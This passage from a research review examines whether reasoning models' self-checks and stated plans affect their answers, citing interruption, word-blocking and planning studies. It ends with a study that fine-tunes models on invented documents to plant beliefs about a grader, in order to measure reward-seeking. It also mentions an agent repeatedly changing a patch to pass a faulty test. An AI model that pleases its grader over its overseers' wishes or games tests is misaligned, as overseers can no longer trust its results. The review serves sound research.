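Removing the checks a model makes by itself tests their effect more directly. Long and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise when a model was about to recheck an intermediate result. At those points, they inserted a sentence instructing the model to move on because the result needed no further checking. They did not intervene when the model reconsidered its whole approach.

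In a selective version, the system looked up 30 similar checks from earlier solutions and interrupted the model only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. The table gives average accuracy over five maths tests.

| Model | No interruption | Interrupt every recheck | Interrupt selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% |
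| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% |

Interrupting every recheck saved 11% to 13% of the tokens but lowered scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The few checks that find errors therefore matter, although most checks change nothing. Long and colleagues argue that their method lowers scores less than stopping at the first answer does, but it also saves fewer tokens. For Qwen3-8B, scores fell by about 0.12 points for each percent of tokens saved with their method, compared with 0.13 points with Kang and colleagues' early stopping.

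Selective interruption saved about 8% to 9% of tokens with little change in accuracy. The small gains for two models are probably noise. QwQ-32B gained 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and lost 2.9 on AIME 2025, and each test has only 30 problems. The saving of up to 20.3% reported in the abstract comes from interrupting every recheck on MATH500, while the selective method saved at most 16.8%.

A cruder approach is to ban the words that often introduce a check. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) blocked words including "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also everyday words such as "I", "we" and "let". As a control, they blocked other words that were about as common. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

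| Test | No words blocked | Reflective words blocked | Equally common words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 63.7% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 38.7% | 41.5% | 39.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.4% | 20.5% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 89.5% | 88.4% |

Blocking the reflective words raised accuracy on three of the four tests. On all four, accuracy was higher than when the control words were blocked. Blocking the reflective words worked less well on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on AIME fell from 15.1% to 10.1%.

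The gains may have come from the limit on answer length. The team limited every answer to 4,096 tokens, but in Kang and colleagues' tests the same 7-billion-parameter model used about 8,400 tokens per AIME problem and scored 52.1%. Under a tight limit, anything that shortens the reasoning can raise the score by letting the model finish. The experiment is more useful for showing that counts of words like "wait" can miss checks, because models that could no longer write "wait" still verified and revised their work in other phrases. A drop in the count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model checks less.

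### What edited text can prove

If a tester changes the written reasoning and the answer changes, the text had some effect. That effect may come from the extra computation that longer text allows rather than from the words, so the tester needs a control that replaces the reasoning with filler. The effect may also come from the edit itself.

A null result is harder to interpret because checks can be redundant. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 23 = 391 in two different ways. If a tester deletes either calculation, the other remains and the answer stays the same, so both appear useless, even though deleting both might change the answer. A tester who removes one check at a time will tend to underestimate what the checks contribute together.

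In one experiment, Li and colleagues selected steps written after the model seemed, from its internal activations, to have settled on an answer. They then replaced each step with text of the same length from another problem. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, which they take as evidence that the steps had no role in the answer. But replacing a random step from elsewhere in the solution lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points. Most steps could apparently be replaced with unrelated text without much harm, so a small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a particular step had no role.

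They also cut solutions short at these late steps and had the model answer immediately. Across all the tests, its scores averaged 2.8 points higher than when they cut at a neighbouring step. The advantage was about 8 points on logical deduction and essentially zero on MATH500 and GPQA. On the harder tests, the model may still have needed some of the text that looked like padding.

Edited text also differs from what the model would have written. The model treats an inserted sentence as its own, and may respond oddly if the sentence doesn't fit what came before. When Long and colleagues inserted a bare "No need to check", the model sometimes wrote that it should check anyway, then entered a loop of repeated attempts. A firmer sentence worked better. If the wording affects the result, some of the lost accuracy may come from the interruption rather than the missing check. Kang and colleagues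 reduced this problem in their training data by having the original model finish each shortened solution. They discarded the cases where its answer changed, which were fewer than 0.5% of the total.

A cleaner experiment would use only text that the model produces itself. The tester stops a solution where the model is about equally likely to begin a check or move on, then samples many continuations from that point. Because the continuations share the same earlier text and chance decides the next word, a difference in accuracy between those that begin with "Wait" and those that begin with "So" would be an effect of that choice. A single check usually changes little, so the experiment needs many samples. At an accuracy of around 80%, reliably detecting a 2-point difference would take roughly 6,000 continuations of each kind. The experiment would also work only where the model might either check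 or move on. Where it almost always checks, the tester would have to force it to move on, and the text would again be unlike its own.

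## Whether models follow their stated plans

A stated plan comes before the work and should shape it, whereas a check tests work the model has already done. A plan therefore raises three separate questions: whether it is sound, meaning that it would solve the problem if carried out correctly, whether the work follows it, and whether having it improves the result.

Suppose a school asks a model to timetable its exams, and the model writes this plan:

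1. List the exams that share students.
2. Give the exam with the most clashes the first slot.
3. Put each other exam in a slot where it clashes with nothing, moving earlier ones if necessary.
4. Give every exam a room with enough seats.
5. Check that no student has two exams at once.

If step 4 left out the seats, the plan would be unsound. The model could follow it exactly and avoid clashes it would otherwise have made, but still put 60 students in a room for 40. With the plan as written, the model might skip step 5 and still produce a good timetable because the list from step 1 was enough help. Or it might follow all five steps of this sound plan and produce the same timetable it would have written without them.

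### Plans that a program can check

Soundness is easiest to test when the plan itself is the answer. In classical planning, a problem specifies a starting state, a goal and the allowed actions, such as loading a package or driving a truck to the next city. A program can carry out the proposed actions one by one and check whether they reach the goal. PlanBench, a common planning test for language models, includes problems about restacking up to five blocks, each solvable in 16 moves or fewer.

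Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new and much harder problems in each of eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 moves. They gave the models no tools. In a second version, they replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which does not affect a conventional planning program but leaves a language model without familiar words.

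| Model or program | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 234 | 234 |

DeepSeek-R1, one of the first reasoning models, did far better than GPT-4.1, which answers without a long chain of thought. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than the planning program, a lead small enough that a different set of 360 problems could reverse it. The program runs on a single processor core and often finishes in seconds.

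Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But with random names it solved seven fewer problems in the domains it recognised and seven fewer in the ones it didn't, so recognition probably explains little of its score. Several of the models' valid plans have more than 200 steps, far more than the models in the Tower of Hanoi tests could reliably manage.

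These scores don't measure whether a model would follow a plan, because the test ends when the plan is finished. Models also reason at length to produce these plans, using up to 65,536 tokens for Gemini, so the plans may be much better than the few lines a model writes before starting a job. *PlanningBench* (2026), a newer test with automatic checking, scores complete and partial success separately. A school timetable that satisfies nine rules out of ten would earn partial credit even though the school couldn't use it.

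Most plans aren't formal enough for a program to check, so testers have another model grade them. These grades can be nearly useless for predicting success. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a model grade plans for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 0 to 3. The correlation between a plan's grade and success on the task never exceeded 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 in one set-up, where it completed 48% of the tasks, and 2.53 in another, where it completed 91%. In the second set-up, however, the software tried several plans and kept the most promising attempt.

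### How closely the work follows the plan

In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen3 models to restate a maths or science problem, list its facts and write a plan before starting the main reasoning. They then measured "commitment", meaning whether the reasoning keeps to what the model has already written. To keep to the plan, the reasoning has to carry out every step in order, without adding any.

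QwQ-32B, a model from the same family, rated 90% to 97% of the solutions as following their plans, depending on the test and the size of the model that wrote the solutions. Claude Opus rated 96% to 100% as doing so. Human raters were stricter, at 83% to 92% for solutions by the 8-billion-parameter model. These rates are high, but the measure doesn't adjust for vague plans, and a plan with steps like "set up the equation" and "solve it" is easy to follow.

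The reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded the model for mentioning the word "plan" in its reasoning. The share of solutions that mentioned it rose from between 32% and 56% to between 82% and nearly 100%, but plan-following, as QwQ-32B judged it, hardly changed. Claude Opus judged over 90% of the references to earlier sections relevant where they appeared. Still, counting mentions of the plan would have wrongly suggested a large improvement in plan-following.

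Sun and colleagues tested whether the opening sections influenced the answer by taking correct solutions, multiplying every number in those sections by a random factor between 2 and 5, and having the model redo the reasoning. The largest model's accuracy fell by 4 to 19 percentage points, depending on the test, and the smallest model's fell by 27 to 50. The edit changed the restated problem and the facts as well as the plan, so the loss can't be attributed to the plan alone. The drop is also measured from 100%, because the comparison includes only problems that the model had solved. The smallest model solves about 29% of AIME 2024 problems, so even with the numbers intact, it would probably fail some of the problems it had solved if it tried them again.

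The team also checked whether planning made the models less willing to correct themselves later. They counted paragraphs that began with phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually". These made up 10% to 14% of the reasoning, compared with 8% to 12% for models trained on the same amount of data without the extra sections, so the models evidently kept the habit of reconsidering. The count doesn't show whether the corrections still worked, since most such checks only confirm what the model has already written.

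Accuracy was about the same with and without the extra sections, though a Llama-based version scored 1 to 4.5 points lower with them. Sun and colleagues mainly wanted reasoning that people could read and audit, and a plan can be useful for that even if it doesn't raise the score.

Models appear to follow plans much less reliably when they have to act in an environment. Oota and colleagues had three models choose a type of plan and write it out, then gave the plan to an ordinary agent that acts one step at a time. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step in order, allowing extra actions in between. On household tasks, web navigation and software repair, 12% to 45% of runs passed. On WebArena, a second web test, 42% to 68% did.

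The models followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, the three models kept to plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, but to plans of six or seven steps in only 5% to 21%. Part of this decline is expected because missing any one step counts as failing the whole plan, and longer plans have more steps to miss. A constant chance of missing each step would account for nearly all of DeepSeek-V4's drop from 37% to 21%, but the other two models' rates fell more than this would predict.

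The checking program agreed only weakly with two human raters (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the raters agreed with each other about as weakly (0.35). Since people often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan, small differences in these percentages mean little.

### What a planning sentence does to the answer

A more direct way to measure a plan's influence is to see what the model does without it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this idea to single sentences. They cut a solution just before a sentence and had the model write 100 new continuations, then cut it just after the sentence and generated 100 more. From the first group they kept only continuations in which the replacement sentence differed in meaning from the original. The sentence's importance is the difference between the final answers in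 the two groups:

importance of S = D_KL(answers without S ‖ answers with S)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two groups have the same mix of answers and grows as their mixes differ more. The model writes all the text itself, which avoids the oddities that come from inserting a tester's sentence.

Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that plan, express doubt or backtrack influenced the answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. When the model had to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations ranked highest instead. The researchers explain that a calculation may be necessary for the answer but already determined once the model has decided to do it.

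In one example, the model has to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, making 20, but this counts a leading zero. It then decides to convert the number to decimal first. The sentence stating that decision sharply raises the chance of reaching the right answer, 19, before the model has done any of the conversion.

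A sentence can score high whether it makes the right answer more or less likely. With two possible answers, a sentence that raises the chance of the right one from 30% to 80% scores 0.58, and one that lowers it from 80% to 30% scores 0.53. The category also includes changes of plan halfway through, so the result doesn't show the effect of initial plans alone. The main analysis covers 20 solutions to ten problems by one 14-billion-parameter model, and the team chose problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On easier problems, a single sentence would be less likely to change the answer.

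### Removing and swapping plans

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, tested larger pieces of text. They trained four small models to write a "preplan" before the plan. The preplan was an analysis of the problem's type, useful concepts and likely pitfalls. They also rewarded the models during training for making the plan agree with the preplan. On MATH500, they then replaced the preplan with a reordered version, an empty placeholder, or the preplan for another problem. The table shows accuracy by majority vote over 16 attempts.

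| Model | Own preplan | Sentences reordered | Placeholder | Another problem's preplan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97.2% | 96.4% | 94.2% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.8% | 82.6% | 80.2% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88.6% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 57.8% | 59.4% | 37.0% |

Wang and Zhang correctly take the collapse in the last column as proof that the models use the preplan. But the preplan's benefit, the difference between the first column and the placeholder, is only 2 to 6 points, while a wrong preplan lowers scores by 22 to 52 points compared with the placeholder. These models had learned to follow an analysis even when it was about a different problem, which is a serious failure of checking. The largest model in *ReFIne* handled that paper's corrupted numbers better because it often reread the question and detected the mismatch.

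If removing a plan changes a model's behavior little, that doesn't show the model ignores plans, because the plan may match what the model would usually do anyway. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave models plans that differed only in which of two records to look up first. On shop customer-service tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up record A first in 91% of runs when the plan put A first, and in 85% with no plan. When the plan put record B first, the model looked up A first in only 0.3% of runs.

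Yet following the plan had no clear effect on the outcome. In complete runs of the shop tasks, Luna succeeded 80% of the time without a plan and 78% or 76% with one. Across three models and three kinds of task, the change in success ranged from −19 to +8 percentage points. None of the differences on the shop and airline tasks was statistically clear. With only 13 to 15 tasks of each kind, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

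Oota and colleagues also found mixed results. Writing a plan before acting raised the success rate in six of their twelve combinations of model and test and lowered it in the other six. Success rates rose much more when software enforced the plan's structure. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 48% to 84% when a coordinating program split the job into subtasks and assigned them. That gain is evidence that the software around the model was better, but it doesn't show that the model became better at following a plan.

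Some studies find that having a plan helps. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, ran a coding agent with four models on 497 software problems. The standard instructions told it to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. All four models solved fewer problems without this plan, and repeating it every five steps helped. Leaving out one phase often did more harm than leaving out the whole plan, but for DeepSeek-R1 much of the harm from leaving out a phase came from badly formatted commands, which ended many runs early. People wrote the plan, so the study measures how well models use good instructions rather than how well they plan.

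*Plans Fade Fast* (2026) points out that removing a plan also shortens the text and changes its structure, so a fair test needs controls such as filler or a shuffled plan. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses a shuffled plan as a control. On shop tasks, agents with the real plan succeeded 7.2 points more often than agents with the shuffled one (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). This is better evidence that a plan's content helps, but it covers only 23 tasks.

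### The Planning Critic in Jules

Jules is Google's coding agent. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (January 2026) announced a second agent for plans that go ahead without human approval. It reviews and refines each plan before Jules runs any code. Google reported a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates, with slightly slower planning.

Google didn't publish the original failure rate, the number or kind of tasks, or how it decided a task had failed. If the figure is a relative reduction, a failure rate of 40% would fall to 36.2%, and one of 10% to about 9%. With 1,000 tasks in each group, even the larger drop would be less than two standard errors. There is also no equal-compute baseline, so Jules might have gained as much by writing two plans and choosing between them. Without the critic's hit rate and false-alarm rate, nobody outside Google can tell whether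 the critic mostly repairs bad plans or rewrites good ones.

Even a well-documented gain from adding a critic wouldn't be evidence that the planner checks its own plans. The critic can only help when the planner has missed a mistake, so a planner that caught all its own mistakes would gain nothing from it. Customers may not care which agent finds an error, but developers shouldn't credit the planner with catching errors that the critic found.

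### When a model should leave its plan

A measure that requires every step in order counts any change of plan as a failure, including sensible ones. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems, when the description already showed where to look, and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. Its failed runs therefore followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Each model also solved some problems only when it had no plan. In the cases the team inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test for the bug. The model then kept changing its patch to pass that test.

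A model is right to depart from its plan when it has learned something that makes the planned step wrong or unnecessary, and the new route still serves the user's goal. Dropping or forgetting a step that was still needed is a fault. A successful result doesn't show which happened, because a model can skip a necessary check and still succeed by luck. Resampling from the point where the model left its plan, as with checks, would give better evidence.

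If someone has approved the plan, the model should also report the change. For example, if the exam hall turns out to be closed on Tuesday, the model should move the exams and tell the school. But skipping step 5 because the timetable looks fine is a fault, even if no student has two exams at once.

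## Training experiments on where checking comes from

A finished model may check its work because it copied the habit from text in which people or other models check theirs, or because reinforcement learning made checks more common when they led to right answers. Checks that were reinforced this way are more likely to help the model reach right answers than copied ones, which may be only a habit of style. Researchers can try to tell the two origins apart by testing a model before and after each stage of its training.

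### One step of training

The best-known recipe for reinforcement learning on checkable answers comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a January preprint, introduced the recipe, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described it in *Nature* that September, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and called the trained model R1-Zero. Each training step has four parts.

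1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 32 questions with known answers.
2. A marking program rewards each solution for a right final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
3. The program compares each solution with the others for the same question. A solution's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
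4. Training makes the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those in the rest less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and all 16 have the required format. The advantage is then 1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces rechecks that found nothing. If all 16 solutions are wrong, none has an advantage over the others, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question.

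R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training, and its solutions became much longer.

### The "aha moment"

At one point in training, R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Guo, Yang and colleagues printed a solution from this period in which the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. They took this as a sign that the model was developing its own ways to reason.

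That reading was plausible because DeepSeek hadn't fine-tuned the model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and the reward depended only on the answer and the format. If checking became common anyway, the reward seemed to be the only possible cause.

But the base model had already read a lot of text, some of it by people who notice their own mistakes, so training may have made an existing habit more frequent. The printed solution is also weak evidence that the check was useful, because the algebra before the interruption is correct and the model begins its second attempt by squaring both sides, as it did the first time. DeepSeek's main model, R1, is even less informative about where checking comes from, because the company first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning.

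d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such moments in more than a million solutions from hundreds of training checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training). Changes of strategy in the middle of a solution were rare, didn't become more frequent with training and seldom improved accuracy. When the researchers triggered a change themselves at points where the model was uncertain, accuracy did reliably improve. Rethinking can therefore help, but these models rarely did it at the right time on their own.

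### The origin of "wait"

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted the word "wait" in solutions by 120 models and, where developers had released intermediate versions, traced when the word appeared during training. Their main sample is 18 runs in which reinforcement learning started directly from a base model that wrote "wait" less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 runs the rate of "wait" stayed below that threshold.

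| Model | Training stage | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 91.4% | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning | 16.9% | 76.0% | under 0.01 | 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 71.2% | 79.0% | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
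| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 35.8% | 89.5% | under 0.01 | 3.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 82.0% | 93.0% | 0 | 1.56 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% | 35.7% | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Reinforcement learning | 52.3% | 84.9% | 5.07 | 12.68 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its gain of 80.6 points overstates how much its reasoning improved, because the base model's low score was partly due to the prompt. The same is probably true of some of the other runs, so the 42.9 points partly come from learning how to respond to a question as well as how to solve it.

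The exception, General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, writes sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here". Kou and colleagues suspect that its base model's pretraining data included reasoning text. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained with the same recipe, stayed below the threshold for the word. The team excluded released models whose published accuracy it couldn't roughly reproduce. It added this rule after seeing some early results, but the count is similar without it, at 22 of 23.

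Fine-tuning had a very different effect. Of 14 models that learned from written reasoning and whose base model didn't use the word, 13 began using it, at a median of 3.54 times per 1,000 tokens. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, mostly starts its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Models evidently learn whichever phrases their examples contain.

OLMo-3 has the clearest history because its developers released every stage of its training. The word was nearly absent after pretraining and appeared during mid-training, a later stage with selected data that included written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its rate, but this increase depended on the recipe. After 400 steps of the developers' recipe, the rate had risen to 1.58 times its starting value. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of reinforcement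 learning, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value.

Training can also remove the word "wait". The team fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it didn't write the word once in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also vanished in a second run with a much higher token limit. The team's first run had left open the possibility that training simply favoured shorter text, because almost half of the fine-tuned model's solutions had hit the limit and earned no reward. In this model, "wait" seems to have been a habit of style that didn't improve the answers.

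All of these runs used only maths problems and models of at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek's. They don't disprove DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero, but they show that a rise in "wait" during training is poor evidence that the model discovered checking, unless someone has first counted the word in the base model's output. Several recent base models, including all four Qwen3.5 models in the study, already use it.

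### Does "wait" follow an error?

To test what the word "wait" signals, Kou and colleagues took a series of correct steps for each problem and made a copy with one arithmetic mistake. The model continued both versions, and a program recorded whether "wait" or a similar word appeared within the next two sentences. The hit rate h is how often such a word appeared after the flawed versions, and the false-alarm rate f is how often one appeared after the correct versions.

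Two formulas from signal detection theory separate a better alarm from one that simply goes off more often:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ is 0 if a model writes "wait" equally often after errors and after correct steps, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The value of c falls when the model writes "wait" more often in both cases. These are the results for "wait" alone in OLMo-3 7B.

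| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The hit rate rose by 26.6 points and the false-alarm rate by only 5.5. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model better at noticing errors, at least when the model already has the habit. The result also contradicted the team's prediction that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common.

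Most uses of the word may still be false alarms. If one step in ten were wrong, about 21% of its uses before training would follow a real error, compared with 24% after training. Checking can therefore become more sensitive to errors even when a large majority of checks are confirmatory, as Kang and colleagues found.

The result comes from a single training run and from planted arithmetic errors, which are easier to spot than a wrong approach. It also doesn't show whether the model then fixed the mistake. In OLMo-3 models that had already been fine-tuned, reinforcement learning changed little. With any revision word counted, d′ went from 0.82 to 1.02 at 7 billion parameters and from 0.97 to 0.86 at 32 billion.

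### Checking without the word

Models that couldn't write "wait" in the word-blocking experiment still checked their work using other phrases. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, a solution by Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no reinforcement learning. The task is to find how many residents of a town own all four of the given items. The model gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible and tries again. It then reaches the equation 900 = 1924, writes that there must still be an error and tries a third approach, which gives the right answer, 73.

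The model flagged both impossible results but did not identify their cause. In its third attempt, it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel out. This base model could therefore detect an absurd result before any reinforcement learning, but it missed the arithmetic errors and reached the right answer partly by luck. Yue and colleagues chose this solution by hand from 2,048, so it isn't typical.

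Counting words therefore can't show whether the models learned to check in the 17 runs without "wait". Their accuracy may have risen because they made fewer mistakes to begin with, or because they learned to check using other words or without writing anything down. In Kou and colleagues' own runs on Qwen models, no phrase like "hmm" or "let me check" replaced "wait". Nearly all the sentences that opened with a word on their list of revision words opened with "however", which can introduce a correction or just a contrast.

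In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied four habits: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. How much a model improved under reinforcement learning depended heavily on whether it already showed these habits. Models without them improved significantly once the team had added them with a small amount of fine-tuning. Because the researchers added the habits themselves, this is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between different models would be. Setting subgoals and working backwards are forms of planning, so the result concerns planning as well as checking.

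Researchers commonly use a language model to label habits, but different models can give conflicting labels. Kou and colleagues compared two language models with a panel of people on 60 sentences written by OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. The panel found that the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One model's labels roughly matched the panel's, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%.

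### Rewarding corrections directly

A developer can also train a model specifically to correct itself. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method called SCoRe, in which the model answers a question and then tries again without outside feedback. On the MATH test, second attempts scored 4.4 points higher than first ones. SCoRe was the first of the methods compared to show a clear gain of this kind.

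The model improved mainly by learning to leave right answers alone. The share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share of wrong answers it fixed rose only from 9.5% to 14.5%.

The study also compared SCoRe with fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and corrected answers. The fine-tuned model was nearly as good at repairing faulty programs from a fixed set, but it was worse at correcting its own answers than before the fine-tuning. Practice on mistakes it hadn't made apparently prepared the model poorly for correcting its own, which may partly explain why the fine-tuning in *First Try Matters* didn't improve correction either. These results are now two years old, and the models were much weaker than today's.

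### pass@k and the dispute over new abilities

Even if reinforcement learning makes good reasoning more common, it may not produce reasoning that the base model was incapable of. Researchers investigate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A tester who draws n answers and finds c correct ones can estimate it as follows:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

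C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen answers are all wrong. With k = 5 and 10 samples, 2 of them correct, 56 of the 252 possible choices contain no correct answer. The chance of at least one correct answer is therefore 1 − 56/252 = 0.778, compared with 0.2 for a single answer.

Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, but lowered pass@k when k was large. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B's results on 821 competition problems outside the training set changed during one training run.

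| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 450 steps the model was right almost three times as often on a single try, but about 43 fewer problems had a correct answer among 256 attempts. The two changes can occur together. For example, if training raises a base model's success rate from 30% to 90% on problem A and lowers it from 2% to zero on problem B, average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

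The training method may explain this. In these experiments the model wrote eight solutions per question, so if it solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, it would have a correct solution to learn from less than 1% of the time. Training mostly reinforces what already works fairly often, and the model can stop producing the rare successes.

Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the base model's score. The trained model also solved almost nothing new. On AIME 2024, the base model of one pair solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. The team concluded that such training makes a model sample its existing reasoning more efficiently and adds no fundamentally new ability. But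 fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k, which fits with how readily fine-tuning teaches a model to write "wait".

Other researchers reply that the training was too short or badly organised. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the same for training that follows a curriculum. The objection about length is reasonable, since the run in the table lasted 450 steps and R1-Zero's lasted 10,400. Yue and colleagues left open whether the trained model would overtake the base model with more training, though in their run pass@256 was still falling when they stopped.

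Evidence from a much larger model suggests that both sides may be partly right. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter base model that had not been fine-tuned on other people's reasoning. They describe an early "discovery" phase that expands the range of problems the model can solve, followed by a longer "sharpening" phase in which it becomes more reliable within that range. The model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026 after the first stage of training, while a 104-billion-parameter version scored 65.3%.

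Tang and colleagues also report that checking emerged spontaneously. But they describe discovery as unlocking "dormant pathways", which implies that the base model already had some of the ability. A recent base model was probably trained on plenty of reasoning written by other models, so testing the claim requires counting checks before the experiment's training as well as after.

On long tasks, making a model more reliable at each step is almost the same as giving it a new ability. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99.4%, which gives it about a 1-in-400 chance of completing a 1,000-step proof. On a three-step problem, the base model already succeeds 86% of the time, and a few extra attempts make up the difference. On the 1,000-step proof, it succeeds only about once in 2 × 10²² attempts, far more than anyone could run. The base model could in principle produce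 the proof, but only in the sense that it could produce any text. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would succeed given an astronomically large number of attempts, and they limit their claim to realistic numbers, up to 1,024. They also tested fairly short problems, so their results don't show that the same training adds nothing on long proofs or programming jobs.

### Training that makes a model side with its grader

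Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to please its grader, and researchers can't tell from scores alone whether a model is doing that or trying to do the task well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

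Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Putting the claims in a prompt wouldn't have worked as well, because a capable model might treat them as false or as part of a test. The documents also need to show the grader and the leadership in conflict. If they mentioned only the grader, a model might infer that the leadership wants the same thing and follow the grader's preference to serve the leadership.

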